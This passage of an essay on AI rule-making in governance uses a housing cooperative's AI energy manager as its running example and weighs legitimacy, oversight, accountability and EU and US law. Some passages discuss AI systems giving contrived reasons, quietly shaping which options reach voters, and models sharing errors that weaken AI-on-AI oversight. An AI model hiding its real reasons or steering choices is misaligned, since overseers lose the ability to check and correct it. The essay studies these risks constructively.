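No single household could escape the mandate, but the members' meeting could still revoke it. This is no longer individual consent, because as many as nineteen of the forty households might have voted the other way. It is closer to Ober's idea of democracy as government without a boss. In a thought experiment called Demopolis, Ober imagines a state whose founders have all agreed to do without one. Real groups aren't limited to people who agree on this, and Pitt, Mertzani and Ober note that some members may want an ultimate boss and reject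 government by anybody else. They answer that a group can't accommodate every view about who should rule, and that human values take priority as long as AI systems are not persons.

An energy manager that sets prices still has little control if the meeting can dismiss it by an ordinary vote. It has more control if nobody knows how to replace it, regardless of its formal powers under the statutes.

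### Reasons that people can understand

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is more concerned with whether people can follow and take part in decisions. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do, much as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate procedures for making public decisions must let people take part in them and understand them.
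2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits both.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to any free space, so books may sit next to kitchen equipment. The workers know why the company does this, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. He thinks this general understanding isn't enough when a government uses force. People facing a tax investigation need to know more than that the system picks out likely tax evaders. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every line of code.

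In principle, engineers could build systems that people understand. Danaher sees three obstacles: companies and governments keep algorithms secret, systems that learn from data often can't show why they reached a result, and each new program interacts with many older ones.

These obstacles matter less when an AI drafts rules than when it makes decisions. A model that nobody understands can still write a clear tariff, and members can debate it as they would one written by a person whose motives they didn't know. They still wouldn't know why the model had discarded other drafts. A household facing a penalty mainly needs to see the limit and its own meter readings, and the model's inner workings matter only if they affected who came under suspicion. So opacity is harmful mostly because it stops people from contesting a decision or noticing discrimination. Where they can do both without looking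 inside the model, Danaher's argument is weaker.

Lazar argues that people who govern with such systems owe explanations to the whole community, as well as to the individuals affected, because the community has to judge whether those people are using their power properly. On this view, the members would need to know the reason for flat 12's penalty, and also whether, say, most penalties fell on families with small children.

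Explanations don't settle disagreements about values. The philosopher John Rawls held that power is legitimate only if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Reuben Binns has suggested extending this idea, known as public reason, to automated decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that it works for basic rights but is too general for most choices about a particular system. For example, if the cooperative lowers the threshold for suspicion, it will catch more cheats and wrongly accuse more honest households. Reasonable neighbours can disagree about the right balance, and no principle they all share will determine where to set the threshold.

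Stone and Mittelstadt therefore find democratic authorisation more promising, where everybody has equal influence over the decision. If forty households vote on the threshold, they each have roughly equal influence. If the supplier sets the threshold, or the AI system learns it from data the supplier selected, the supplier has more influence than any household.

### Freedom from domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. A slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time and the slave could not stop him. On this account, forty comfortable households are unfree if somebody else has power over their heating and they cannot control how that power is used.

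Domination in Pettit's sense requires an agent with a will, so software with no interests of its own might harm people without dominating them, as a storm does. But the supplier and the board do have wills, and either might dominate households through the software. The board, for example, could change the settings to punish an awkward neighbour. If nobody can reliably direct the system, any harm it does to the households may be bad luck rather than domination, though whoever insists on keeping it could still be dominating them.

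Pettit also proposes testing whether people who lose a public decision can put it down to tough luck rather than somebody's ill will. A household can see a penalty that way if any other household would have paid it, but not if it discovers that the board had the system watch it more closely than its neighbours.

On this account, the clearest danger is an AI enforcer that cuts off the electricity before anyone can appeal. An AI that only drafts rules can't compel anybody, but it could have what *The Constitutional Dimension of AI* (Simoncini, 2026) describes as a "cybernetic" power to govern people's behaviour by controlling the information that reaches them. Members who see only the drafter's forecasts may never think of objecting, so the right to object would give them little protection.

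### Do better results give a right to rule?

Some people would accept less say in return for a warm flat and a lower bill. Danaher sets out the general argument as the philosopher David Estlund formulated it. If political questions have better and worse answers, and some people know the better answers more often than others, then decisions seem more likely to be legitimate when the more knowledgeable people make them. Estlund calls the result epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, and Danaher observes that the same reasoning favours algorithms that outperform people.

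Estlund denies that expertise gives anyone the right to rule. A dietitian may know what you should eat, but has no right to make you eat it. Estlund thinks rulers must be able to justify their rule in terms that everyone subject to it could reasonably accept, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. It's also unclear what an AI system would be an expert in. Forecasting evening demand better than anyone else doesn't qualify it to decide how much more the other households should pay to keep a pensioner warm.

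Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and outcomes, because a respectful procedure that reliably led to terrible decisions would not be legitimate.

There is a good argument for AI rule-making that doesn't depend on epistocracy, or rule by the most knowledgeable. Most people accept that legislatures may delegate rule-making to unelected experts, even though few voters could follow the reasoning behind a safety standard for medicines. If a legislature can delegate to officials, it is not obvious why it could never delegate to software.

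Software may even be a better delegate than a human official. Officials get tired, hold grudges and treat similar cases differently. An auditor can test software on ten thousand invented cases to see whether a surname affects the result, but can't rerun an official's decision with one fact changed. Danaher cites Tal Zarsky's argument that limiting officials' discretion could protect minorities from unconscious bias, and that members of a privileged majority may prefer human officials because they expect favourable treatment. Danaher cautions that programmers can build the same biases into software. The law professor Cary Coglianese argues that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than people are, although he worries that an automated state would show less empathy.

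A group may also choose to delegate decisions to an AI system. If the cooperative's members voted 38 to 2, after an open debate, to let the AI system set tariffs within fixed limits for a year, it would be odd to overrule them in the name of self-government.

Legislatures delegate power to agencies for their expertise and flexibility. Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that an agency gives these up when it relies on software it doesn't understand, which weakens the case for its own authority.

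Their main example is from Arkansas, where in 2016 the human services department stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled people needed and used an algorithm instead. The system reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Some severely disabled people went for hours without food, medicine or a way to reach the toilet. Officials admitted that they didn't know how the system worked, and the department and its partners conceded in court that they had missed the errors the residents' side found. A court ordered the department to stop using the system.

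Colorado's benefits software is an even clearer case of rules made without authority. It applied more than 900 rules that the state had never put through public rulemaking. The software denied food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to state law, and required staff to ask applicants whether they were beggars. Calo and Citron attribute such errors mostly to programmers' mistakes and inattention. These rules determined who received help, although no legislature or agency head had decided on them.

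Stone and Mittelstadt object that Calo and Citron confuse legitimacy with competence, since an agency wouldn't gain a right to rule by understanding its software perfectly. That is true, but it doesn't defeat the argument. The legislature gave the agency authority because of its expertise. If the agency loses that expertise, it keeps its formal authority, but the legislature's reason for granting it is gone. Calo and Citron still recommend adopting technology where it makes an agency more expert or more responsive, and an AI assistant that helped a nurse notice overlooked needs might do both.

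The same cases show that software is easier to inspect only if somebody has access to it, knows how to test it and has a reason to try. In Arkansas, the people who wrote and sold the software were unable or unwilling to explain it.

The argument from choice is the strongest of the three, but it justifies only some kinds of delegation. People who buy a flat in the cooperative next year will not have voted, so a permanent transfer of power would bind them to a choice they never made. A mandate that expires unless the meeting renews it avoids most of this problem.

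Voters also have to know what they are authorising. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that citizens must at least know which AI systems their government uses and what those systems can do. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers for this purpose. He also wants citizens to decide whether governments should use AI at all in fields such as child protection, a choice that technical standards usually leave out. American agencies don't disclose which regulations AI drafted, so voters can hardly have authorised it to draft any particular one.

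### A right to a human decision

Even an accurate decision with a proper mandate might wrong somebody if no person made it. A human judge can answer for a sentence and has to live under the same law as the defendant. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* in which the speakers agree that a doctor who persuades patients before treating them is better than one who simply gives orders, even if both can cure the disease. Tasioulas had argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) against judging AI only by how well it satisfies people's preferences, because procedures and participation have value of their own.

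Tasioulas is developing new human rights for an age of AI, such as the right to a human decision, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. Such a right could bar AI systems from making certain decisions, or let people opt out or appeal to a person. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, sees a right to a human decision-maker emerging from laws such as Europe's data protection rules. Bhorat, in *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, proposes a wider but still qualified right that would cover automation in general.

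The right to a human decision fits enforcement best. For example, a household accused of cheating could insist that a neighbour hear its explanation. The right fits drafting badly because a tariff isn't a decision about any one household, and the members' vote on it is already a human decision.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq has replied that people would often be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. Human judgment can also be biased and hard to explain, so a right to a human decision could leave people with a worse one. This reply is strongest on questions of fact, such as whether flat 12 used more than its share. It is weaker when somebody has to decide whether a sick child excuses the overuse, because members may want that judgment to come from someone who has to face them at the next meeting.

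The case for the right also can't depend on AI being unable to explain itself or respond to individual circumstances, because language models can already discuss a decision patiently and at length with the person affected. But they can't resign, lose anything by apologising, or live under the penalty they recommended.

OxTalks, the University of Oxford's events site, describes the right roughly as one not to be subject to fully automated decisions. A nominal review like Uber's could formally satisfy it. A right to appeal to somebody with the time, information and power to change the result would give more protection, but to fewer people. The cooperative could easily afford such appeals for a few disputed penalties a year, but they would be very expensive for a large platform.

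### The responsibility gap

Legitimate rulers are also supposed to answer for what they do. Suppose the AI system cuts a flat's heating on a cold night and a baby falls ill. The board may not have known about the cut, the supplier may not have predicted it, and blaming the software would achieve nothing. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that when a machine learns from experience, nobody may have been able to predict its behaviour well enough to deserve blame. Other philosophers, including Peter Königs, doubt that such gaps are a serious problem.

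Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the dispute into mathematics. They propose four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome among individual people and AI agents:

1. *Attributability*: only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility.
2. *Foreseeability*: nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given their action and what they knew.
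3. *Non-vacuity*: at least one share is large enough to matter.
4. *Completeness*: the shares add up to 100%.

Tibebu and Shemtaga then consider a feedback loop in which people and AI agents respond to each other. Each AI agent has two scores from 0 to 1, one for how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and one for how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The agent's autonomy is the product of the two scores, and Λ is the lowest autonomy of any AI agent in the loop. They argue that no member can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ.

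If the smallest loop containing both people and AI has |C_min| members, the foreseeability axiom limits their combined responsibility to

|C_min| × (1 − Λ).

Attributability rules out giving the rest to anyone outside the loop. Completeness requires the total to be 1, so the axioms contradict each other whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|.

The proof doesn't need non-vacuity. In the paper's invented trading firm, the smallest loop has three members, so the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. When Λ is 0.621, the shares can add up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If the trading agents become more autonomous and Λ rises to 0.700, the shares can add up to only 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. One-tenth of the responsibility then belongs to nobody, and more auditing can't assign it unless the auditing also makes the agents less autonomous.

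The theorem sets no limit on the autonomy of AI systems in groups without such a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe a government where four AI systems do work such as drafting policies and summarising comments, and twenty officials review everything before acting. The AI systems receive no feedback from the officials during the same decision, so there is no loop. A cooperative that asked its AI system for one draft tariff a year would be similar. But if the system changed prices every hour in response to households that were responding to its prices, the smallest loop could have two members, with a threshold of 0.5.

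The theorem also applies only to single-locus accountability, which divides all responsibility into individual shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to groups instead. Courts already do something similar when they hold each of several defendants liable for an entire shared harm.

The foreseeability axiom is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills her. The chance of this was one in six, so the axiom limits his responsibility to about 17% and leaves the other 83% unassigned. The axioms therefore contradict each other even in a case with no AI and no loop. Most people would hold the man fully responsible because he chose to take the risk. They could hold a supplier fully responsible for the same reason if it knowingly sold a system whose behaviour nobody could predict.

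The axioms can also hold without helping a victim, because they let AI agents carry some of the responsibility, and software can't pay compensation. The formula behaved as Tibebu and Shemtaga had calculated when they tested it on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but those tests didn't include any real organisations.

A group can close much of the gap by agreement. The cooperative's contract could make the supplier pay for wrongful penalties and power cuts, and its statutes could make the board explain them, whether or not either had foreseen them. The family with the sick baby would then know to ask the supplier for money and the board for an explanation, even if nobody deserved all the blame.

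### Do people accept decisions made with AI?

People seem to care whether an AI system decides or only helps. Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people about European Union decisions made by politicians alone, as they are now, by AI systems alone, or by both together. Respondents tended to see decisions by AI systems alone as illegitimate. They rated the process and results of joint decisions about as highly as those of decisions by politicians alone, but thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone.

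Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals about work, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some participants, chosen at random from those available for each part, first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Some also explored a display that showed an AI model's predictions of how strongly other participants would support the proposal and let people hear those participants talk about their experiences. Fulay and colleagues then told everyone that the decision had gone against them.

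The display increased trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of the decision by 0.77. It also increased willingness to abide by the decision by 0.34, though this result is less certain. The interview made people feel more heard, but it also seemed to weaken the display's effect. Among people who had done the interview, the display increased trust by only 0.18 (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants had invested more in the process and so reacted worse to losing. The display had no meaningful effect on people's opinions of the policies.

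The AI system in this experiment interviewed people and predicted their views but had no power to decide anything, so the results are better evidence about AI as an assistant than as a ruler. The outcomes were also staged. Supporters of the higher minimum wage saw a selection of participants who mostly opposed it, and opponents saw mostly supporters, so the display always matched the announced result. People who saw it therefore gained trust in a collective decision that nobody had made. One participant who had not seen the display correctly suspected that the process was "rigged". A similar display might make a cooperative's losing voters more willing to accept a tariff, even if the supplier had secretly chosen which neighbours each household heard.

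## Which decisions should be reserved for people, and how could that be enforced?

The cooperative's members can limit their AI system's mandate by reserving some decisions, which means that the rules forbid anyone to delegate them to an AI system. The best candidates are decisions about who makes the rules, including what the AI system may do, because mistakes there make other mistakes harder to correct. The members can delegate most other decisions if they attach conditions. Compliance is hard to prove in both cases, because a tariff that a chatbot wrote can look exactly like one that a volunteer wrote.

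### Limits on what an AI system may decide

Caputo suggests adapting the doctrines that American courts use to control expert government agencies. His analysis, which he calls preliminary, is about AI systems that help govern AI, but the doctrines also fit an energy manager fairly well.

Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The phrase comes from a 1928 Supreme Court case about a law that let the president raise or lower customs duties by up to half in order to equalise production costs at home and abroad. The Court upheld the law because Congress had said what the president should aim for. The cooperative could similarly tell its AI system to keep evening demand below 90 kilowatts without raising any household's bill by more than 5%. If it only told the system to "improve the tariff", the system would be free to decide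 what counts as an improvement.

In practice the doctrine has been a weak limit on agencies. The Supreme Court struck down two delegations for lack of such a principle in 1935, and none in the next ninety years. A cooperative that wants effective limits should therefore write them as numbers.

Courts have been stricter when an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, which they call a "major question". Congress must have granted such a power clearly. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that a general clause in the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push electricity companies from coal to other sources. By the same reasoning, a clause that lets the cooperative's AI system "manage demand" would not let it cut off a flat's heating. The members would have to vote for that power by name. Critics complain that nobody knows in advance which questions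 judges will call major, but the cooperative could avoid this problem by listing its major questions in its statutes.

Caputo also warns against delegating too little. Congress would have to rebuild itself to do every agency's work, and the cooperative's members would gain nothing by recalculating each hour's allocation. But an expert need not decide the limits of its own powers. In 2024, for example, the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of the statutes they administer. Similarly, if the AI system's supplier thinks "manage demand" includes selling stored power, the members' meeting should decide whether it does.

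### Conditions on how it decides

Judges often can't tell whether an agency's decision is correct, but they can check how the agency reached it. In 1983 the Supreme Court reviewed a safety agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The agency had concluded that the automatic belts would do little good because people could easily detach them. The Court ruled against the agency partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone, an omission the judges could notice without knowing how to design a car.

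A member who knows nothing about electricity could review a tariff in the same way, by asking whether the AI system considered a free allowance for every flat and, if so, why it rejected the idea. This is a good reason to keep the discarded drafts.

Agencies must also give their true reasons, and can't invent better ones later. In 2018 the US Commerce Secretary said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal emails and memos showed that he had wanted the question from the start, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. In 2019 the Supreme Court found his stated reason contrived.

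A language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its recommendation, and unlike an official, it has no colleagues whose emails might reveal the real one. Caputo hopes that studying models' internal workings, and monitoring the reasoning they write down before answering, will eventually reveal more about an AI system's reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. Meanwhile, the members could test a stated reason by changing the facts. For example, they could delete flat 12's six evenings of excess use from a copy of the data. If the system still recommends penalising the flat, those evenings were not the reason.

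Courts also hold agencies to their duty to consider public comments. In 1977 an appeals court refused to enforce a federal rule on smoking fish because the Food and Drug Administration had not disclosed the scientific data behind it or answered the objection that its heating requirements would make whitefish unsaleable. Caputo thinks that AI systems which propose rules should have to consider and respond to human input, because the people affected often have local knowledge that the rule-maker lacks. For example, a night-shift nurse in the cooperative could point out that a cheap midday rate is useless to people who sleep during the day.

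### Setting a risk threshold

Caputo applies these lessons to AI companies, which must decide when a new model is capable enough to need a full safety evaluation. Suppose a company asks an AI system to propose a cutoff score on a biology test, and any model that scores above it gets the full evaluation. The company's guiding principle is that every model able to help an amateur make a dangerous virus must be fully evaluated.

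The AI system proposes a threshold score of 70, on the grounds that weaker models have been harmless. Its record contains the results of ten earlier models, all of which had the full evaluation. Three were dangerous, with scores of 62, 74 and 81. A manager with no training in biology can see that a threshold of 70 would have missed the model that scored 62, so the stated reason is false. Outside biologists might add that the test ignores laboratory skills. Accepting more risk in return for faster releases would be a major question, which the company's directors would have to decide openly.

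Caputo does not make it entirely clear how much of this he would delegate. He first suggests that people should design critical risk thresholds, or at least closely instruct and oversee the AI systems that do. Later he finds it reasonable to delegate threshold-setting, although an accountable person might still need to accept or reject the result. The two positions are compatible if people decide how much risk to take and the AI system works out which score corresponds to that level of risk. But the manager could catch the mistake only because the company had fully evaluated all ten earlier models. If it had fully evaluated only those scoring above 70, the record would not have shown that the model scoring 62 was dangerous.

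### Would agencies only pretend to be open?

In a later essay, Caputo argued that AI could make government bureaucracy easier for outsiders to examine. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, objects that this assumes an agency's stated reasoning is what led to its decision. He thinks officials mostly make their decisions outside the public process and treat it as a formality. If so, AI would help them write better justifications but would not change their decisions, because it would not change what they want.

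Broughel also expects AI to make public comments less useful. A detailed technical comment used to take a lot of work to write, which suggested that the writer had something at stake and knew something about the subject. If anyone can produce one with almost no effort, officials may discount them all, and informed people may stop commenting. Even before chatbots, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake.

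The evidence that the comment process is a formality is mixed. Broughel himself cites a survey of 52 government offices, almost all of which reported that comments had led to some substantive change in their rules. The offices were describing their own conduct, so they may have exaggerated. Fake comments would also be a much smaller problem in a building with forty households, where a board member can knock on the door to check.

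In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need better incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks advanced AI could help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions directly.

This reply is convincing only if the overseers can see more than the published justification. An AI system that read only the Commerce Secretary's official explanation of the census question might have found it sensible, because the evidence that it wasn't his real reason was in the emails.

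### Reserving constitutional rules

None of these conditions will last if the AI system can influence the rules that impose them. The cooperative could therefore reserve the following decisions for its members:

- who may join, vote or lose their membership;
- what the AI system should aim for, and what it may do without asking;
- how members measure its performance;
- who hears appeals;
- whether to renew or replace it;
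- how to amend any of these rules.

Members can replace a bad tariff at the next vote, but a bad amendment to the statutes could abolish that vote. Amendments are also rare. If the members amend the statutes twice a year and spend 20 hours on each amendment, this takes 40 hours of volunteers' time, far less than checking 350,000 hourly allocations would.

It is harder to say how much of each decision the members must keep. If they reserve only the final vote, the AI system can still write the amendment and choose what to leave out. If they ban it from drafting, the only lawyer in the building may end up writing the amendments, and members who write poorly would lose a useful assistant. The members could instead write down an amendment's purpose and the main alternatives before anyone consults the system. The system could then put their choice into legal language and check for contradictions,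 much as professional drafters do for legislators.

A decision reserved for people can still be a bad one. Twenty-one households could vote to take away the rights of the other nineteen, perhaps against an AI system's advice. The statutes would still need to protect some rights from the majority.

### A minimum number of people

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider setting a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a choice by agreeing among themselves. The minimum would apply in high-stakes fields such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure, and would depend on what each field needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible.

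For the five-seat board with two AI members, such a minimum could require every decisive coalition to include at least two people. Ordinary majority voting would violate this requirement because one person and both AI systems can pass a motion. The board could fix this by requiring at least two human votes for any motion to pass.

But those same three members could still defeat a motion. If two people want to cancel a penalty and the other three members object, the motion gets only two of five votes and the penalty stays. To apply the minimum to keeping rules as well as changing them, the board would have to let two people outvote the other three members. Any two of the three people would then always get their way, so on a board this small, a strict minimum has the same effect as taking away the AI systems' votes.

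Requiring a minimum number of people to approve a rule, even a high one, can fail to protect their control if an AI system sets the agenda. Only households vote on the cooperative's tariff, so any coalition that can pass one includes at least 21 people and no software. Yet in the earlier example, the AI system left a free allowance off the shortlist even though 24 households wanted it. Raising the minimum from 21 households to all 40 would not put the allowance back on the ballot.

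The cooperative could also require a person to approve the shortlist, but the chair might sign it without looking at the discarded drafts. Letting any five households add their own tariff to the shortlist would work better. The 24 could then propose a tariff that restores the free allowance and pass it by 24 votes to 16, if they thought of it. Besides the minimum, Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether AI systems shape the alternatives that reach people.

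### European law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the broadest legal duty of human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that a high-risk AI system enable the people overseeing it to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard its output. The fuller text on the legal website activemind.legal adds that they must be able to override or reverse the output and halt the system, for example with a stop button.

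None of this is binding yet. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, such as surgical robots.

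Even then, Article 14 will mostly require that people be able to overrule a system, without requiring them ever to do so. It sets a minimum number of people only for systems that identify somebody remotely from a face or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though legislators may waive this for the police and border authorities.

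The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias may be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law puts most of the responsibility on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. In experiments, general training in AI did not stop doctors from accepting bad advice, which supports this concern.

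The cooperative's AI system might not be covered by Article 14. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists safety components of critical infrastructure, including heating and electricity supply, as a high-risk use. But according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely to improve performance, efficiency or convenience don't count. A supplier that sold its energy manager as a way to lower bills would have a good argument that Article 14 did not apply, even though a mistake could leave a flat cold in January. The Act also doesn't list drafting laws or a group's own rules as a high-risk use.

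Under the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close the account of someone who works through an app such as Uber. Platforms must appoint enough people to oversee their automated systems, give them the training and authority to override decisions, and not punish them for doing so. Protection from punishment might have helped the officials who warned about Robodebt. Workers can demand an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If a decision violated a worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

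Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so there is hardly any evidence yet of how well it works. Platforms could still respond with nominal reviews like Uber's. The directive covers decisions about individual workers and leaves platforms mostly free to use AI to write the rules those workers must follow.

### Proposals in American states

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, wants to reserve lawmaking for people. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write...* (2026), she planned to introduce an amendment to the state constitution on 7 December 2026 that would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Two-thirds of both houses would have to approve the amendment before it went to the voters.

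Under the proposal, legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, and Krell does not want to ban it from drafting outright. But a law would be invalid if AI were found to have replaced human judgment in making it. Krell did not explain who would determine this, or how. The law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that such a ban needs to be precise about what it forbids and who it applies to.

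Present practice also complicates the case for a ban. Staff members write many bills, and lobbyists write others that legislators adopt with few changes. A legislator who introduces a lobbyist's bill without reading it has given up as much judgment as one who does the same with a chatbot's bill. Coglianese worries that legislators might stop thinking problems through, but also told NPR that AI could reduce errors and prejudice in lawmaking.

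A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, *HB3567*, would stop state agencies from using automated decision systems for certain functions without continuous, meaningful human review, and would require an impact assessment first. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee in March 2026, and it had not become law.

### Can anyone detect a breach?

A ban on AI drafting is difficult to enforce because finished text rarely shows who wrote it. For now, mistakes sometimes reveal that AI was used. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that congressional staff are using Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, and that the lawyers who prepare legislation say these drafts take longer to repair than it would take to write the bills from scratch. Better models will make fewer such mistakes, so AI drafting will probably become harder to detect this way.

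Even proof that AI wrote the text wouldn't show who chose the policy. A legislator might have spent months choosing a policy and then asked a chatbot to put it into legal language. Another might have asked a chatbot what the policy should be and typed out the answer by hand. Krell's amendment is aimed at the second legislator, but software that detects machine-written prose would be more likely to flag the first.

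Most of what the public knows about the use of AI to draft laws comes from people who volunteered the information. For example, Alexander Kolodin, a Republican legislator in Arizona, said he had used ChatGPT to help draft part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes. Fewer legislators would admit to using AI if the admission could help opponents overturn a law.

A rule that requires people to produce something is easier to enforce. The cooperative could require two named members to write down a proposed amendment's purpose and at least two alternatives before it accepts the amendment. Anyone can check whether those notes exist. The two members could still have a chatbot write the notes at home, but they would then have to answer their neighbours' questions at the meeting, which is difficult if they have not thought about the proposal.

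### Who could object?

Someone must also have the right to sue. In US federal courts, claimants generally must show that the defendant caused them a concrete injury that the court can remedy. A tenant who lost a legal protection when HUD repealed a regulation might qualify, but a person who simply objected to living under rules written by AI probably would not. State courts can set looser requirements.

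The most likely challengers are therefore people who dislike a law for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a factory owner could use Krell's amendment to attack a pollution law. But people who would have benefited from an option that AI left out may never learn that they lost anything.

European law lets more people complain but guarantees them less. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act may report it to the national authority, which then decides whether to act. The data protection rule in the SCHUFA case gives individuals stronger rights, but only over decisions about themselves. A small group can give its members more rights than either system does. The cooperative's statutes could let any household inspect the AI system's records without having to show harm, and let any five households demand a new vote.

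### What disclosure would add

Those households would need records to inspect. For each rule that AI helped to make, an agency or a cooperative could save the model's name, its instructions, its drafts, the changes people made, and the name of a person who takes responsibility for the result. Outsiders could then see which options the model had offered and how much of its draft survived. They cannot currently find out either of these things about most American regulations.

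A duty to keep records also makes some breaches visible, because an inspector can see that a file is missing without guessing who wrote the rule. Suppose an agency makes 100 rules a year and breaks its own requirements in ten of them. An inspector who checks five at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one of the ten, and one who checks 20 has about a 90% chance. If a file is missing, a court could presume that the AI system determined the rule unless the agency proves otherwise, much as one German court did with SCHUFA's scores.

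Records also leave out whatever an official asked a chatbot on a private phone. They may show that a lawyer changed thirty clauses but not whether the lawyer questioned the policy. Officials who know outsiders will read their instructions may write them to make a good impression, as Broughel would expect. Random checks would work better if inspectors could question the people involved as well as read the files.

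The penalty has to leave people with a reason to be honest. If any sign of excessive reliance on AI made a law void, officials would have a strong reason to hide it, and people who had relied on the law would suffer for somebody else's mistake. American courts sometimes leave a faulty regulation in force while the agency repairs it. The cooperative could similarly keep a tariff in force for 60 days after discovering that the tariff's records were missing, then let it lapse unless the members had debated it again and voted to keep it. If the board had hidden the records, the members could elect a new board at the same meeting.

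## How could people keep the ability to overrule and replace an AI regulator?

The members of the housing cooperative could reserve every important decision for themselves, keep perfect records and still find that they can't manage without the AI system when they want to dismiss it. To prevent this, they need ways to notice that something is wrong, a procedure that works when they object, and a tolerable way to run the building the day after they remove the system. No single safeguard provides all three. Most of the evidence on these safeguards is indirect, because few groups have had to remove an AI regulator they depended on.

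| Safeguard | What it counters | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate drafting, enforcement and judging | One system producing both the rules and the evidence about them | A second supplier and more disputes | Fairly good for human judges, weaker for a second AI model |
| Independent information | Metrics that make a bad rule look good | Volunteers' time | Good, from experiments on reviewers |
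| Appeal to a person who can reverse the decision | Penalties that nobody examines | Hearings and delay | Scandals where appeals were too weak |
| Expiry dates | Delegation that continues through inertia | Repeated votes | Mixed, from legislation |
| Overlapping authorities | One body controlling every option | Duplication and conflicting rules | Good for fisheries and irrigation, little with AI |
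| Right to leave | Rules that ignore unhappy members | Smaller shared savings | Limited |
| Drills | Lost skills and costly removal | A month of higher bills | Common practice, few measurements |

### Separating drafting, enforcement and judging

Suppose the cooperative's AI system misidentifies a resident's electric wheelchair charger as a heater. It drafts a limit that is too low for that flat, flags the flat for exceeding it, and reports that the limit is catching cheats. The members could instead let one system draft tariffs, buy the monitoring from another supplier, and have neighbours judge disputes. Törnberg recommends separating functions like this. He also recommends choosing AI reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and having them record their judgments before they see each other's.

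Different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve, which is when people are most tempted to let one model check another.

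Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much a second checker helps. If the two checkers accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

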